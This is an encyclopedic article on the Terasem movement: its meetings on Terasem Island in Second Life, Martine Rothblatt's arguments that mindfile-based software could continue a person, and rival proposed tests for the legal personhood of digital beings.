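# Terasem Island in Second Life and the Terasem colloquia on digital persons

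## Terasem, its island in Second Life and its yearly meetings

Terasem is a small American movement whose members hold that a person can outlast the body as stored data, and that future software could bring that person back to conscious life. It belongs to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including death. Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur, started it with her wife, Bina Aspen Rothblatt, and its first organisation dates from 2002. From 2005 Terasem held a colloquium each December on the legal status of the revived patients, cyborgs and conscious programs it expected to see. The first few took place in Florida. From 2009 the colloquium met in an amphitheatre on Terasem Island, a region of the virtual world Second Life, where speakers and listeners took part through on-screen avatars.

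The name Terasem joins "tera", for Earth, to "sem", for seed, after Earthseed, a religion that Octavia Butler invented for her novels. Giulio Prisco, a writer and virtual-reality consultant who joined the movement in 2011, quotes its four tenets in Turing Church's *Terasem*: "life is purposeful, death is optional, god is technological and love is essential". Gabriel Rothblatt (2013) gave the longer version in *Terasem Movement Transreligion*. In it, the purpose of life is diversity, unity and "joyful immortality". Death is optional because people whose records survive are only waiting for revival. Human beings bring about God by developing technology together, and this work depends on the love that connects them.

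Three organisations formed around these ideas. Terasem Movement, Inc., a charity in Melbourne Beach, Florida, ran the meetings and published the talks. The Terasem Movement Foundation, founded in 2004 and based in Vermont, runs LifeNaut, a free online service that stores people's personal records, and looks after BINA48, a talking robot head modelled on Bina Rothblatt. Terasem Movement Transreligion, also founded in 2004, is legally a religious body. Gabriel Rothblatt presents it as compatible with spiritual and humanist outlooks, and its rituals include meditation and uploading personal information.

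In Terasem's vocabulary, a mindfile is a digital file of someone's thoughts, memories, feelings and opinions. Mindware is the software, so far hypothetical, that would run a mindfile as a conscious mind. The result would be a mindclone, which some speakers call a "cybertwin". Terasem calls consciousness that runs on a computer cyberconsciousness. It also broadens the meaning of biostasis, which in cryonics means preserving a body at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope of later revival. In their call for papers, published in The Kurzweil Library's *7th Annual colloquium on the law of futuristic persons* (2011), the organisers add "cybernetic biostasis", the archiving of a person's memory and personality so that future mindware could restore their consciousness. A person with a good enough mindfile could therefore, in a sense, be in biostasis without a frozen body.

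### Two anniversaries and a model from space law

Terasem held two meetings a year, each on an anniversary. The workshop on 20 July, the date of the first Moon landing, covered "geoethical nanotechnology", Terasem's phrase for building things atom by atom under a system of consent, review and audit. This relates to revival because frozen patients would probably need repair at that scale, and a mind in storage might want a new body. The first workshop, in 2005, was webcast. Its speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the Nobel laureate Barry Blumberg, according to *July 20, 2005 Terasem talks webcast* (2005) from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think-tank with many transhumanist fellows. The colloquium on law, held on 10 December, International Human Rights Day, grew out of a mock hearing about a fictional conscious computer at the International Bar Association's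 2003 meeting.

Rothblatt had made her career in satellites before she moved into biotechnology, and she modelled the colloquium on one in space law. Her lecture at the first meeting, on 10 December 2005, opens the first issue of *The Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*, by Rothblatt, Dedon and colleagues (2006). She told the audience that about thirty technologists and lawyers held the first Colloquium on the Law of Outer Space in 1958. They concluded that national sovereignty could not extend upwards without limit once satellites were crossing every border, and that someone had to be legally responsible for each object in orbit. The group met every year and drafted treaties. Nine years after its first meeting, an international treaty barred national sovereignty over space, and by her count another on liability followed six years later. She wanted to follow the same process for "transhuman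 persons", starting with an agenda of legal issues and then moving on to drafts, with years to spare.

The comparison is weaker than she made it sound. The lawyers of 1958 were responding to something that had already happened, since Sputnik had orbited the Earth in October 1957. (Rothblatt said that no animal had yet been in orbit, but the dog Laika had, in November 1957.) In 2005 nobody could point to a conscious program or a revived patient, so anyone drafting rules for one had to guess what it would be like. Rothblatt relied on Kurzweil's forecast that computers would reach human-level intelligence within twenty years, and she worried that humans and transhumans might come into conflict if the law lagged behind. She was patient about the timetable, though. Anissimov (2008) reports in *Michael Anissimov reports from Colloquium on the Law of Futuristic Persons* that she told the fourth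 meeting the series might go on for ten, twenty or thirty years.

The term for the beings in the colloquium's title changed twice. It was first "transhuman persons". By December 2006, when the attorney David Calverley (2007) spoke in Melbourne Beach, it was "transbeman persons", and it was still in use a year later, when Rothblatt (2009) lectured on corporate personhood as a model for such beings. At that 2007 meeting, the philosopher Max More (2008) explained that a transbeman person claims the rights and obligations that go with being human but falls outside accepted notions of legal personhood, whereas "transhuman" suggests a being that started out as human. The new term could therefore include an artificial mind that nobody had copied from a person. In 2008 the organisers settled on "futuristic persons".

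### The move to the island

Linden Lab opened Second Life on 23 June 2003. IEEE's *Second Life* describes it as a three-dimensional world with no game to win, where users build the objects and places themselves, trade in a virtual economy, and talk by voice or text. Users can own land, and a web link can teleport a visitor's avatar to an exact spot on it.

There seems to be no public record of when Terasem Island opened. In July 2007 the nanotechnology workshop was still held by video and conference call, according to Nanowerk's *Geoethical nanotechnology workshop to explore downloading human minds* (2007). The earliest dated event on the island is the next year's workshop, on 20 July 2008, which Terasem Movement, Inc. announced in Nanowerk's *4th Annual Workshop on Geoethical Nanotechnology* (2008). Terasem Movement, Inc. also organised the later meetings there, so it presumably ran the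 island, though who held the land is unconfirmed.

About 45 people came to that first workshop. Prisco (2008) says in *Report on Terasem's Geoethical Nano Conf in SL* that "a good half" of them were unknown to the organisers and did not call themselves transhumanists. Rothblatt opened and closed the programme. Doug Mulhall, a journalist who writes on nanotechnology, spoke about bioterrorism, and Catherine Baldwin, general manager of the cryonics company Suspended Animation, drew lessons for cryonics from the military and the drug industry. Afterwards the organisers left the slides on display for passing avatars on the beach behind the amphitheatre.

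The law colloquium took longer to move to the island. In December 2008 the Rothblatts still hosted it in person in Melbourne Beach. Anissimov, a transhumanist writer who went to record the day, mentions that the Rothblatts covered his expenses and put him up in an oceanfront hotel. The keynote speaker, the engineer Steve Mann, wore his camera glasses on stage and projected whatever he was looking at onto the screen behind him. A year later the colloquium was held in the island's amphitheatre, where Fred and Linda Chamberlain gave their talk on 10 December 2009 (Chamberlain and Chamberlain, 2011).

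From then on, sessions followed a set pattern. The 2011 call for papers asked for a title and a 100-word abstract, and offered newcomers help with finding their way around Second Life. Each speaker had twenty minutes to present slides, followed by twenty minutes of discussion. The meeting ran from 1 to 4 p.m. US Eastern time, which left room for at most four talks. The 2016 programme kept the same timings for talks and discussion, and listed the speakers' avatar names. Audience members had avatar names too, and Prisco attended as Eschatoon Magic.

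The colloquium never drew more than a seminar-sized audience to the amphitheatre. The 2011 notice describes the proceedings as open to the general public of Second Life, but The Kurzweil Library's *Colloquium on the Law of Futuristic Persons* (2012) gives a limit of fifty attendees, invited by the sponsor. About fifty people attended in 2008. Terasem put the talks online for free and printed many of them in its journals, so more people may have read them than attended.

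### Speakers and guests, 2009 to 2016

Few of the people who spoke on the island held academic posts in law. The Chamberlains were pioneers of cryonics who had founded the Alcor Life Extension Foundation and had come to distrust cryonics organisations, including some they had worked with. In the 1970s they had left one whose patients later thawed. They proposed that a person's cybertwin should act as trustee while the original lay frozen. Elizabeth McClellan, who spoke in December 2010, was a second-year law student at the University of Memphis. Her talk began as an entry in a student writing competition. *Out of the Chinese Room, Into the Courtroom* (McClellan, 2011) makes a case for treating a self-aware computer as a legal person, and is among the most closely argued legal papers the series produced.

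The July workshops continued in the same place. The 2011 workshop dealt with transplants, prosthetic limbs and other hybrids of body and machine, and consisted of two talks in two hours. Prisco (2011), in *7th Terasem Workshop on Geoethical Nanotechnology in Second Life*, recalls that it ended with a discussion of the civil rights of future AIs and the threat they might pose to people. The subjects of the two series therefore overlapped more than their titles suggest.

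By 2015 the organisers were booking better-known names. The theme that December was "Moral and Legal Imperatives for Sentient AI", and Hypergrid Business' *Artificial intelligence discussed at SL forum Thursday* (2015) lists five speakers:

- Susan Schneider, a philosopher, on whether an AI can be conscious and whether a person who uploads survives or merely leaves a copy behind
- Zoltan Istvan, a novelist then running for US president as a transhumanist, who gave the keynote on how existing social institutions would cope with virtual life
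- John Havens, author of *Heartificial Intelligence*
- David Wood, editor of *Anticipating Tomorrow's Politics*
- Stefano Vaj, author of the Italian book *Biopolitica*

An earlier IEET notice (2015) also listed Jack Sarfatti, a physicist whose ideas about faster-than-light communication and time travel have a following. Schneider's question matters most for Terasem because the movement's promise depends on the answer, and the organisers deserve credit for including it.

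Rothblatt also lent the island to others. On 15 May 2014 it hosted an event for OpenWorm, a project to build a complete digital model of a worm. OpenWorm's coordinator, Stephen Larson, spoke alongside Philip Rosedale, the founder of Second Life, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and Christopher Benek, a Presbyterian pastor. IEET streamed the discussion and invited viewers to donate on Kickstarter or inside Second Life (IEET, 2014).

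### What the organisers saw in a virtual venue

Prisco thought the 2008 workshop had brought transhumanist ideas to people who had not encountered them before and had shown that a virtual world could host a serious conference. As evidence for the second claim, he noted that people muted their microphones when asked and asked good questions. Prisco was not a neutral judge, since he made his living from 2006 to 2009 by developing virtual worlds for clients. The attendance still supports his first claim, because a meeting in a Florida beach town, with the hosts paying for hotel rooms, was unlikely to draw twenty-odd strangers.

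The subject of the meetings was another reason to hold them in a virtual world. If some future persons were going to be software, they could attend there on the same footing as everyone else. The Chamberlains made this point in 2009, when they imagined their cybertwins taking part in the conferences. The 2015 publicity called Second Life "very primitive" beside the worlds in which many futuristic persons would live. It predicted that two new platforms due in 2016, High Fidelity and Project Sansar, would set off a wave of interest in virtual worlds, but Terasem moved next to Zoom.

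The move to the island also came at an unlucky time. Prisco (2014), in *Virtually Sacred, by Robert Geraci*, dates the heyday of transhumanism in Second Life to 2006 to 2009, after which the press lost interest in the platform and events became rarer. The law colloquium moved there in December 2009, as that period was ending. In July 2011, Terasem had just repaired its island after what Prisco calls "digital heavy weather", and he thought the island was one of the last places, perhaps the only one, where transhumanists still met in Second Life.

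### Geraci's reading

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion whose avatar was Soren Ferlinghetti, did fieldwork among these people. He attended a 2007 seminar in Second Life on transhumanism and religion and many similar events over the next two years, and devoted a chapter of his book *Apocalyptic AI* to his findings. Geraci argues, in the summary by Prisco (2010) in *Book Review*, that the hope of copying minds into machines repeats the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief, in which the believer lives in a divided world and expects to pass into a better one, in a glorified body, forever. On this view, transhumanism is a religion without gods or miracles.

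In his second book on the subject, *Virtually Sacred*, Geraci argues that virtual worlds can serve as sacred spaces because they give a sense of location and direction that a flat web page lacks, and because a scattered group can gather around a building even if the building is only data. He calls these worlds "authentic fakes", a phrase he borrows from David Chidester, another scholar of religion. An amphitheatre on a private island might give a movement with scattered members such a place to gather. However, most of the religious projects that Geraci describes in Second Life were abandoned, including a detailed copy of the Basilica of San Francesco in Assisi, a project Prisco had directed.

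Prisco cheerfully accepted the word "religion", but he thought Geraci exaggerated the dualism, the setting of mind against body and cyberspace against the physical world. Prisco regards brains and bodies as good machines and thinks engineers will eventually build better ones. This answers the charge of despising the body. It does less to answer the objection that the scheme requires a mind to be separable from the particular brain it runs on, and Terasem's mindfiles plainly depend on this assumption.

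The reading fits part of Terasem very well. One of the three organisations is a religious body by its own account, and at the July 2009 workshop Rothblatt said that "we must get religiously fanatic about galactic colonization". At the first workshop on the island, Philippe Van Nedervelde, spokesman for a nanotechnology institute, introduced the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a new group whose founders wanted a religion based on science. The Order soon stalled because its founders could not agree on what it stood for. In the printed version of the talk, *Awaken the Universe*, Van Nedervelde (2008) moves within a page or two from the regulation of nanotechnology to the case for letting people live as long as they like. The reading fits the December colloquium much less well. McClellan argued from statutes, cases and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and a reader can accept or reject her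 argument without any view on immortality.

### After Second Life

It is not clear when Terasem last used the island. The 2016 programme is the latest sign of a meeting there, and Terasem is still restoring its archive of colloquia from before 2020. By December 2020 the colloquium had moved to Zoom, with Prisco as co-organiser. Loraine Rhodes, who had led the organising team and edited the journals from the Florida office, stopped editing them that year. Terasem names Prisco and Gabriel Rothblatt as editors since 2023.

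Terasem Movement, Inc. itself then came to an end. A notice in Live Forever Club's *Terasem Movement Foundation (TMF)* says that it would combine with the Foundation from 1 April 2021, under the Foundation's name. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Terasem Movement* are consistent with this, showing net assets of $3.66 million at the end of 2020 and none a year later. The charity's annual spending had fallen from about $390,000 in 2011 to $180,000 in 2020, although those sums cover all its work and not just the meetings. Terasem's *About* explains that the two journals became one, which the Transreligion, Terasem's religious arm, now publishes. The Transreligion thus took over the papers of the colloquium, which had begun as a meeting of lawyers.

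The subject changed as well. Terasem lists eleven colloquia from December 2020 to December 2025, none with the law of futuristic persons as its theme. The first, on space expansion, emerging technologies and human rights, comes closest. The July meetings have mostly been about space, with speakers such as the physicist Frank Tipler and the Mars advocate Robert Zubrin. The December meetings turned to consciousness and AI. Rothblatt spoke in 2021, in a session on preserving consciousness beyond physical death. In 2023 the speakers included Blake Lemoine, the engineer who had said that a Google chatbot was sentient. Geraci spoke in 2024 at a session on the spiritual side of AI and cyberconsciousness, which Terasem (2024) describes as a "very intense" three hours.

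The July 2025 meeting considered whether people should still want to send astronauts to settle space or should leave the job to AI. Prisco, the host, opened with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to Turing Church's *Next Terasem Colloquium on December 14* (2025). The organisers devoted the December meeting to AI alone because, as Terasem (2025) puts it, artificial general intelligence and "even arguably conscious AI could arrive any day". The speakers, including the philosopher David Pearce and the novelist David Brin, discussed the current state of AI and where it is going. The recording is in Turing Church's *Video Terasem Colloquium December 14 2025* (2025). As of July 2026, Terasem's list had no entry for that year. Since 2022 the December colloquium has met on the 14th, the anniversary of the day the last astronauts left the Moon, instead of on Human Rights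 Day.

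## The claim that a person can live on as software

Most of what Terasem wanted from the law depended on the claim that software built from a person's records could be that person, and not just a good likeness. Martine Rothblatt defended this claim in talks and papers from 2006 onwards. Rothblatt (2012), in *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person*, starts from the view that "the person IS their consciousness". On this view, the same consciousness could run in a body grown from stem cells, in a machine built atom by atom, or purely as software, so two revived versions of a person would not have to look alike.

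Ordinary life gives this view some support. People remain themselves as their minds change, and Rothblatt points out that many of our thoughts and memories differ from those we had twenty days ago. Doctors already replace organs, and nobody thinks a patient with a mechanical heart has died. She asks why someone should not also count as alive if a mechanical brain could carry on their mannerisms, memories, beliefs and values.

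The standard American definition of death is the irreversible end of either circulation and breathing or all brain function. Rothblatt (2007) bases her argument in *Why Transbemans in Biostasis are Alive* on the word "irreversible". She counts a being as alive if it could act autonomously under the right conditions, and a stored mind that software could restart would qualify. She expected doctors and lawyers to object that medicine does not accept such revivals, and that the definition exists to make sure organ donors are dead. She replied that technology moves fast, citing how far aircraft had come in fifty years. By 2012 she had concluded that people whose consciousness comes back "never really died", and that the state should void their death certificates.

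The point about death is sound, because if a mind really has restarted, its stopping was reversible. But a person compiles a mindfile while alive, and the brain keeps working. If engineers ran the file as software the next morning, the person and the program would exist at the same time, and nothing would have stopped or restarted. The argument therefore applies better to a frozen patient, whose own brain might work again, than to someone who leaves only records.

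### From questionnaires to a mindclone

Rothblatt thought the records could be enough because she believed a character is made up of small units. In *Are we Transbemans yet?*, Rothblatt (2008) calls them "bemes", by analogy with genes. Her examples are the image of one's mother, a tendency towards honesty and the ways one smiles. A mindfile would collect a person's bemes, and mindware would organise them into human patterns of thought.

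Rothblatt described the process in a July 2007 talk, printed in Terasem's *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* (2008). A trial version of mindware reads the files of someone who has given informed consent, works out settings that match the person's patterns of thinking and feeling, and merges those settings with the files to form a one-off operating system. The programmers revise the mindware and try again until the system shows autonomy, then give it access to information and communication and prepare it for testing. The hard part is working out the settings, and Rothblatt did not explain how software would do this.

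Terasem did build the stage for collecting mindfiles. Its first website for this was CyBeRev, short for "cybernetic beingness revival", and LifeNaut came later. CyBeRev asked members whether they consented to revival as software and, separately, whether they would accept a new body. It also offered them more than 100,000 questions by William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist at the US National Science Foundation. Answering them all at ten seconds each would take about 280 hours.

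Bainbridge's later work gives an idea of what such questions measure. In Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2023), he reports on a phone app that collected answers from 5,081 Americans. It presented 100 short descriptions, such as "love order and regularity". Users rated each from 1 to 8, first for how good it is to be like that and then for how well it described them. For the love of order, the two ratings correlated at 0.54, so people's accounts of themselves partly reflected what they admire. Psychologists usually sort such answers into five broad traits, but Bainbridge found fifteen dimensions when he determined the number statistically. He considers the usual five only a starting point for describing an individual, and he suggests that a fully valid measure might also require observing how people behave.

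### One mind, one vote

If software can be a person, copying it seems to multiply the person. Rothblatt (2006) wanted lawyers to replace "one man, one vote" with "one mind, one vote". Anissimov reported that at the December 2008 colloquium, Rothblatt turned this into a rule that copies of a mind are the same mind until someone proves otherwise.

Rothblatt took the method of proof from transgender medicine, in which patients had to satisfy two psychologists before a surgeon would operate. *Mindclone Technoselves* (Rothblatt, 2013) defines this "real life test" broadly enough to cover any deep belief about oneself. The person must live by the belief for a year and, in weekly or twice-monthly interviews, persuade one or two mental health professionals that they have put it into practice and that their overall health has improved. A digital copy that believed it had become someone new would go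 through the same process with "cyber-psychologists", a profession that does not yet exist, and then ask a judge for an order of "cyberbirth".

Suppose a woman named Ruth dies and leaves a mindfile, and working mindware exists. A company revives her twice, once as software in a virtual world and once in a regenerated body. Under Rothblatt's rule, both versions are Ruth. The state either cancels her death certificate retroactively or issues a new birth certificate, and the two versions share one legal identity and one vote. Ten years later, the Ruth with a body has moved abroad, adopted a religion and no longer wants to be Ruth. She hires a lawyer and spends a year in interviews with psychologists, who certify that she has changed enough to be a new person. The court grants her a birth certificate, or what Rothblatt calls a "beingness certificate", and she gets her own vote, while the software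 version remains Ruth.

The software version could have brought the case instead. Rothblatt would let one version of a person seek to separate from another that was self-destructive, much as in a no-fault divorce. She expected few to want this, because a person with several versions could be in more than one place at once and combine "the novelty of youth and the wisdom of age".

The rule would prevent anyone from winning an election by copying themselves, but it leaves open how the two Ruths would cast their vote if they disagree before they separate. According to the magazine The Escapist, Rothblatt's 2014 book *Virtually Human* assumes that a person and their mindclone will vote the same way. The rule also treats whichever version applies to leave as the new person. If both have drifted equally far from the dead woman, the first to apply gives up the name. This would keep the public register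 in order, but it would not settle which of them, if either, is Ruth.

Rothblatt answered the complaint that the process is slow by saying that growing up and becoming a naturalised citizen are slow too, and that people value what they have worked for. Another objection was that some mindclones might pass the test without deserving to. She noted that many incompetent people are already citizens, and she thought professional standards for the psychologists would reduce the errors.

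A harder objection is that copies will have different experiences and soon become different people, however well they synchronise. Rothblatt answered that a single brain also holds conflicting feelings. She noted that we say we are "of two minds", yet maintain "the fiction of a singular, constant identity". However, conflicting wishes in one head share a memory and a body, so they have to be reconciled somehow. Two versions living apart share neither, so her answer works only for copies that keep exchanging their experiences. Calling identity a "fiction" also creates a problem for her. The law can treat any number of bodies as one person if that is useful, but a dying person who hopes to wake up wants more than legal recognition as the same person.

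### The cybertwin as trustee

Fred and Linda Chamberlain wanted to put the idea into practice. Because they distrusted cryonics organisations, they wanted someone else to enforce their wishes, including that neither be revived without the other. Fred had written a story, *BioQuagmire*, in which a frozen couple leave a sealed letter that allows only their own clones, once grown up, to decide whether to revive them. When the Chamberlains discovered CyBeRev, they replaced the clone with a cybertwin.

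In their 2009 talk on the island, Chamberlain and Chamberlain (2011) make the cybertwin both trustee and beneficiary of the frozen person's trust, with unrestricted power to decide on revival. It would know its original's wishes better than any stranger and could apply them to situations the original had never foreseen. Before handing over control, the couple would use Rothblatt's interviews or Bainbridge's questionnaires to check how well the cybertwin matched its original. Once technology allowed, the cybertwin would oversee the upload of the frozen brain and join with it in a single "hyperbeing". A 2011 addendum describes cybertwins earning money online to pay for revivals and watching over dying cryonicists by webcam.

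The plan fits poorly with Rothblatt's rule on copies. The Chamberlains borrow her principle that a medical procedure needs the consent of the person it affects, and they treat refusing to be revived as roughly equal to consenting to suicide. This reasoning holds only if the cybertwin and the patient are one person. If they are two people, a beneficiary is deciding whether the owner of the money is ever revived. Yet the Chamberlains also imagine the two signing an agreement once the cybertwin is "legally independent", and under Rothblatt's rule a copy becomes independent only by proving that it has become someone else.

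They acknowledged that a cybertwin might have no counterpart to the fast emotional pathways of the amygdala, to much of the brain's web of associations, or to the body chemistry behind many feelings. Being one might feel "colorless". They called all this guesswork, but a trustee with such gaps could misjudge the choices it was there to make.

Two years earlier, at the 2007 colloquium in Florida, Bainbridge had said that in his experience the link between user and avatar varied enormously, "only occasionally fulfilling the definition of second self" (Bainbridge 2008). He had spent 2,000 hours studying the online game World of Warcraft and had 24 avatars across several virtual worlds. Maxrohn, a priest named after his uncle, was rather like Bainbridge but more pessimistic. Lunette worshipped a moon goddess, though Bainbridge had no religion. When his daughters played Nintendo games, they never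 thought of themselves as Mario, who was "their friend, toy, pet, or puppet".

The sociologist Bainbridge's account describes himself, his family and other players, and is not a survey. It still counts against Terasem's expectations, because Rothblatt thought mindware would grow out of efforts to personalise avatars and that games were leading the way. If players often use avatars to be somebody else, a record of what an avatar did is a poor guide to its owner. Bainbridge still expected some avatars to become second selves and outlive their owners, but he thought they would go on changing. He called them "cyclones", which is short for cybernetic clones and also the name of a whirlwind that never keeps its shape.

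### The Mind Uploading Experiment

In her 2007 talk, Rothblatt proposed a way to test the claim. Two psychologists would each interview a living person for 25 hours over a year. Later, two psychologists would do the same with the software made from that person's mindfile. If the two teams compared notes and agreed, with a probability above 80%, that they had met the same consciousness, the software would count as the person's continuation.

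She based the 80% on published questionnaires about self-consciousness. When the same people take one of these twice, their two sets of scores have a correlation of about 0.8. This correlation measures how well the test preserves the differences between people, but she misread it as an 80% chance of getting the same score again. It also does not give the probability that two sets of interview notes describe one mind.

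The experiment could still rule out a particular version of mindware if the software clearly failed. A pass would show that the software was a convincing likeness, but the design has no controls to show how convincing. The psychologists should also meet software built from a sibling's file, or an actor who has studied the person's file. If they accepted those as the same person too, a pass would mean little.

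By 2012 Rothblatt had changed the design. In the version that Bainbridge quotes in Terasem's 2023 issue, the psychologists review the person's "digitized interactions" instead of interviewing the living person, and compare them with interviews of software that draws on a database of the same interactions. This would let Terasem test people who had already died, but it makes the test partly circular. Anything missing from the database would be missing from both sides of the comparison, so the psychologists could not notice it.

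Terasem does not appear to have published a result from the experiment. No title in the contents lists of its *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*, which run to 2026, announces one. Rothblatt called the experiment a "multi-decade test", so the lack of a published result does not in itself mean that it has failed.

### Objections to the claim itself

Even a perfect score would leave the question of consciousness open. For the experiment, Rothblatt defined consciousness as a pattern of thinking and feeling typical of a particular person. Software might reproduce the outward pattern without having any experience, and interviews would not detect the difference. In *Health beyond the carbon barrier*, Farman (2019), an anthropologist who attended the 2007 colloquium, connects Rothblatt's way of thinking to a wider transhumanist habit of treating both mind and matter as information. On that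 view, a complete enough description of a mind is close to being a mind itself.

Rothblatt replied that nobody has direct access to another mind. Courts rely on psychologists to decide whether a defendant knew right from wrong, and doctors rely on them to judge whether a patient can give consent. She thought similar expert judgments would suffice for software. She answered those who believe consciousness needs neurons by saying that people had once believed flight needed feathers.

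The reply shows that it is unreasonable to demand certainty. But a psychologist who interviews a defendant already knows that human beings are conscious and is only trying to find out what the defendant understood. With software, the dispute is over whether it is conscious at all. Its programmers have also tuned it to give the right answers, so those answers are weaker evidence than a human being's would be.

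Copies also raise a logical problem. If each of the two revived Ruths is the Ruth who died, they must be the same person, yet one can die while the other lives. Rothblatt would say that they are two instances of one identity. This use of "identity" is coherent, but it describes a type, as when two copies of a book are the same novel, and people who fear death usually fear for the particular copy.

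The philosopher Derek Parfit offered another response in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that when one person divides into two, neither is strictly identical to the original, but the original has lost nothing that matters, since memories and character continue in both. This is probably the best position open to Terasem. Terasem would have to give up the claim that the person never died and argue instead that this kind of death is not so bad. The argument also requires that memories and character actually carry over.

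A mindfile is a weak basis for the claim that a person can live on as software. It contains only what people thought to record and were willing to share, and much of what a brain holds, such as skills, habits and half-forgotten scenes, is never put into words. In *How Can a Mindclone Be an Exact Copy of a Person's Mind?* (2011), Rothblatt conceded that a mindclone cannot be an exact copy. She compared a mindclone and its original to identical twins, who are not exact copies either because their genes switch on and off at different times. The comparison is awkward for her, since twins are two separate people. Her better argument is that people also lose memories and change their minds without ceasing to be themselves. On that view, a person can survive some degree of loss, but neither she nor her critics have said how much.

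Terasem's own writers have since identified more gaps. In the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2025), Bainbridge argues that simulations of the dead concentrate too much on individuals. Human beings are social, he writes, so preserving someone also requires data on the people around them and how they saw one another. He uses his own family to show how this might work, starting from a 1939 wedding whose participants have all died. In the same issue, Ruben Novoa, a neuroradiologist and vice president of Terasem's religious arm, worries that leaving out painful experiences might distort the revived personality, but that including them exposes private matters.

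### How far the software has got

The collection of personal data for mindfiles has gone reasonably well. Novoa reports that two developers, Bruce Duncan and Matt Stevenson, finished merging CyBeRev into LifeNaut in 2024. The combined site includes expanded versions of Bainbridge's questionnaires, which Stevenson and Bainbridge presented in Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2024). Novoa recommends keeping a daily diary, recording short videos of everyday behaviour and asking friends and relatives to contribute. He thinks twenty minutes a day for five years, or about 600 hours, produces a strong mindfile.

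Novoa states that no true mindware exists. He studies cognitive architectures, which are computer models of how people think, and hopes to combine one of them, ACT-R, with a large language model.

His verdict must also apply to BINA48, the robot Hanson Robotics built from Bina Rothblatt's mindfile, since it cannot be running mindware if none exists. Macmillan's page for *Virtually Human* calls BINA48 "the world's most sentient robot" and credits it with "spontaneous thoughts". The Escapist says more modestly that it can hold a conversation, make facial gestures and give press interviews. Neither the publisher's description nor these abilities are evidence that BINA48 is sentient.

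Language models have made it much easier to imitate particular people. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou, Shaw and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer as that person would. The participants filled in a large social survey, took a personality test and played economic games, then did it all again two weeks later. On the survey, participants repeated their earlier answers 81% of the time, and the models predicted those earlier answers 69% of the time. The models were therefore about 85% as accurate as the participants on the survey, compared with 66% on the economic games.

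A two-hour interview provides far less material than Novoa's 600 hours or the 100,000 questions on CyBeRev, so a mindfile could probably support a better imitation than this one. That would help anyone who wants to leave descendants something to talk to. It is less helpful to Rothblatt's experiment, because the researchers also tested models given only a person's age, gender, race and politics. Those models still scored 71% on the survey, against 85% with the interview. Much of what looks like knowledge of an individual on such a test is knowledge of similar people, and a panel of psychologists could easily mistake one for the other.

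## Rival tests for which digital beings are legal persons

If software built from Ruth's mindfile turned out to be conscious, its legal status would have to be decided even if everyone agreed that it was not Ruth and that she was dead. An artificial mind built from scratch would raise the same problem. The colloquium's speakers therefore needed a test for legal persons that did not depend on personal identity, and between 2006 and 2010 they proposed several conflicting ones.

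In law, a person is anything that can hold rights and duties, and corporations already qualify. Calverley (2007), the attorney who spoke in Florida in December 2006, wanted to keep the word "human" for the species and use "person" only for what the law creates. He noted that the Latin *persona* first meant an actor's mask and only later the human being behind it. None of the main speakers required human birth, but they disagreed about what to require instead.

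### Rights for those who value them

Rothblatt gave the most generous answer. At the December 2008 meeting in Florida, as Anissimov reported, she concluded that rights such as citizenship should go to those who value them, "regardless of their physiology, or lack thereof". She had given her reasons there a year earlier, in her lecture on corporate personhood. Rothblatt (2009) argues that living things organise themselves, exchange matter and energy with their surroundings, reproduce and adapt according to a chemical code. Electronic life could do all this according to a numerical code, she argues, so its material is no reason to deny that it is alive. She added that everyone is already "bio-electronic", because billions of people would soon die without the electronics that deliver their food and water. That does not help her case, because people can depend on a technology to survive without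 it being part of them.

Valuing rights was only the first step in Rothblatt's procedure. She proposed to treat each new transbeman as an immigrant from cyberspace, free to live, work and save, and entitled to due process. It would become a citizen if it wanted to and passed the same real-life test with psychologists that she proposed for copies. Alternatively, a judge could order the registrar to issue a birth certificate listing the parents as unknown, which she thought would make the being a natural-born US citizen. That is doubtful, because a birth certificate is only evidence of a birth, and the Constitution gives citizenship to persons "born or naturalized" in the country.

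She also set two conditions. First, she did not expect the law to change until someone had demonstrated cyberconsciousness. Second, as Rothblatt had argued in 2006, a transbeman that a court cannot punish in a civil case cannot meet a person's obligations, and so cannot have a person's rights. The importance of the first condition is easy to overlook in the comparison with immigrants, since nobody doubts that an immigrant is a person.

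### A checklist with a cut-off

Wesley DuCharme, a psychologist who had worked for years on decision aids, spoke at the same 2008 meeting. He preferred measuring things to defining them, and he suggested treating personhood like a hiring decision, in which an employer adds up the results of several tests. DuCharme (2010), which Terasem printed after his death, calls the tool the Personhood Analysis List, or PAL. It had ten features and an open slot for others. A being would get one point for each feature it had, and a score above some cut-off would make it a person. Anissimov heard a version with scores from 1 to 10. The public would help choose the features, their weights and the cut-off, and would then check the results against common sense. DuCharme's daughter had Down syndrome, and he wanted to make sure that any such system counted people like her as persons.

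The table applies DuCharme's one-point system to a person in a deep coma and to a chatbot whose maker has told it to ask for rights. The scores are illustrative, since DuCharme did not score anyone himself, and several are open to argument. To pass the Turing test, a machine must converse by text so well that a judge cannot tell it from a human.

| Feature | Person in a coma | Chatbot told to ask for rights |
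|---|---|---|
| At least half human DNA | 1 | 0 |
| Passes the Turing test | 0 | 1 |
| Looks human | 1 | 0 |
| Exhibits emotion | 0 | 1 |
| Claims to be a person | 0 | 1 |
| Can speak | 0 | 1 |
| Moves through its environment | 0 | 0 |
| Fits a formal description of a person | 0 | 0 |
| Its personhood is in everybody's best interest | 1 | 0 |
| Suffers from not being a person | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **3** | **4** |

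The chatbot scores higher than the patient, so any cut-off low enough to include the patient also includes the chatbot. DuCharme would change the weights. If DNA counts three times, the patient scores five and the chatbot four, so a cut-off of five includes only the patient. A conscious mindclone could still pass, because it would have the chatbot's four points plus one each for fitting the formal description, for the common interest and for suffering. But a judge cannot simply observe whether software suffers or has the inner capacities of a person, which is what the court was trying to find out.

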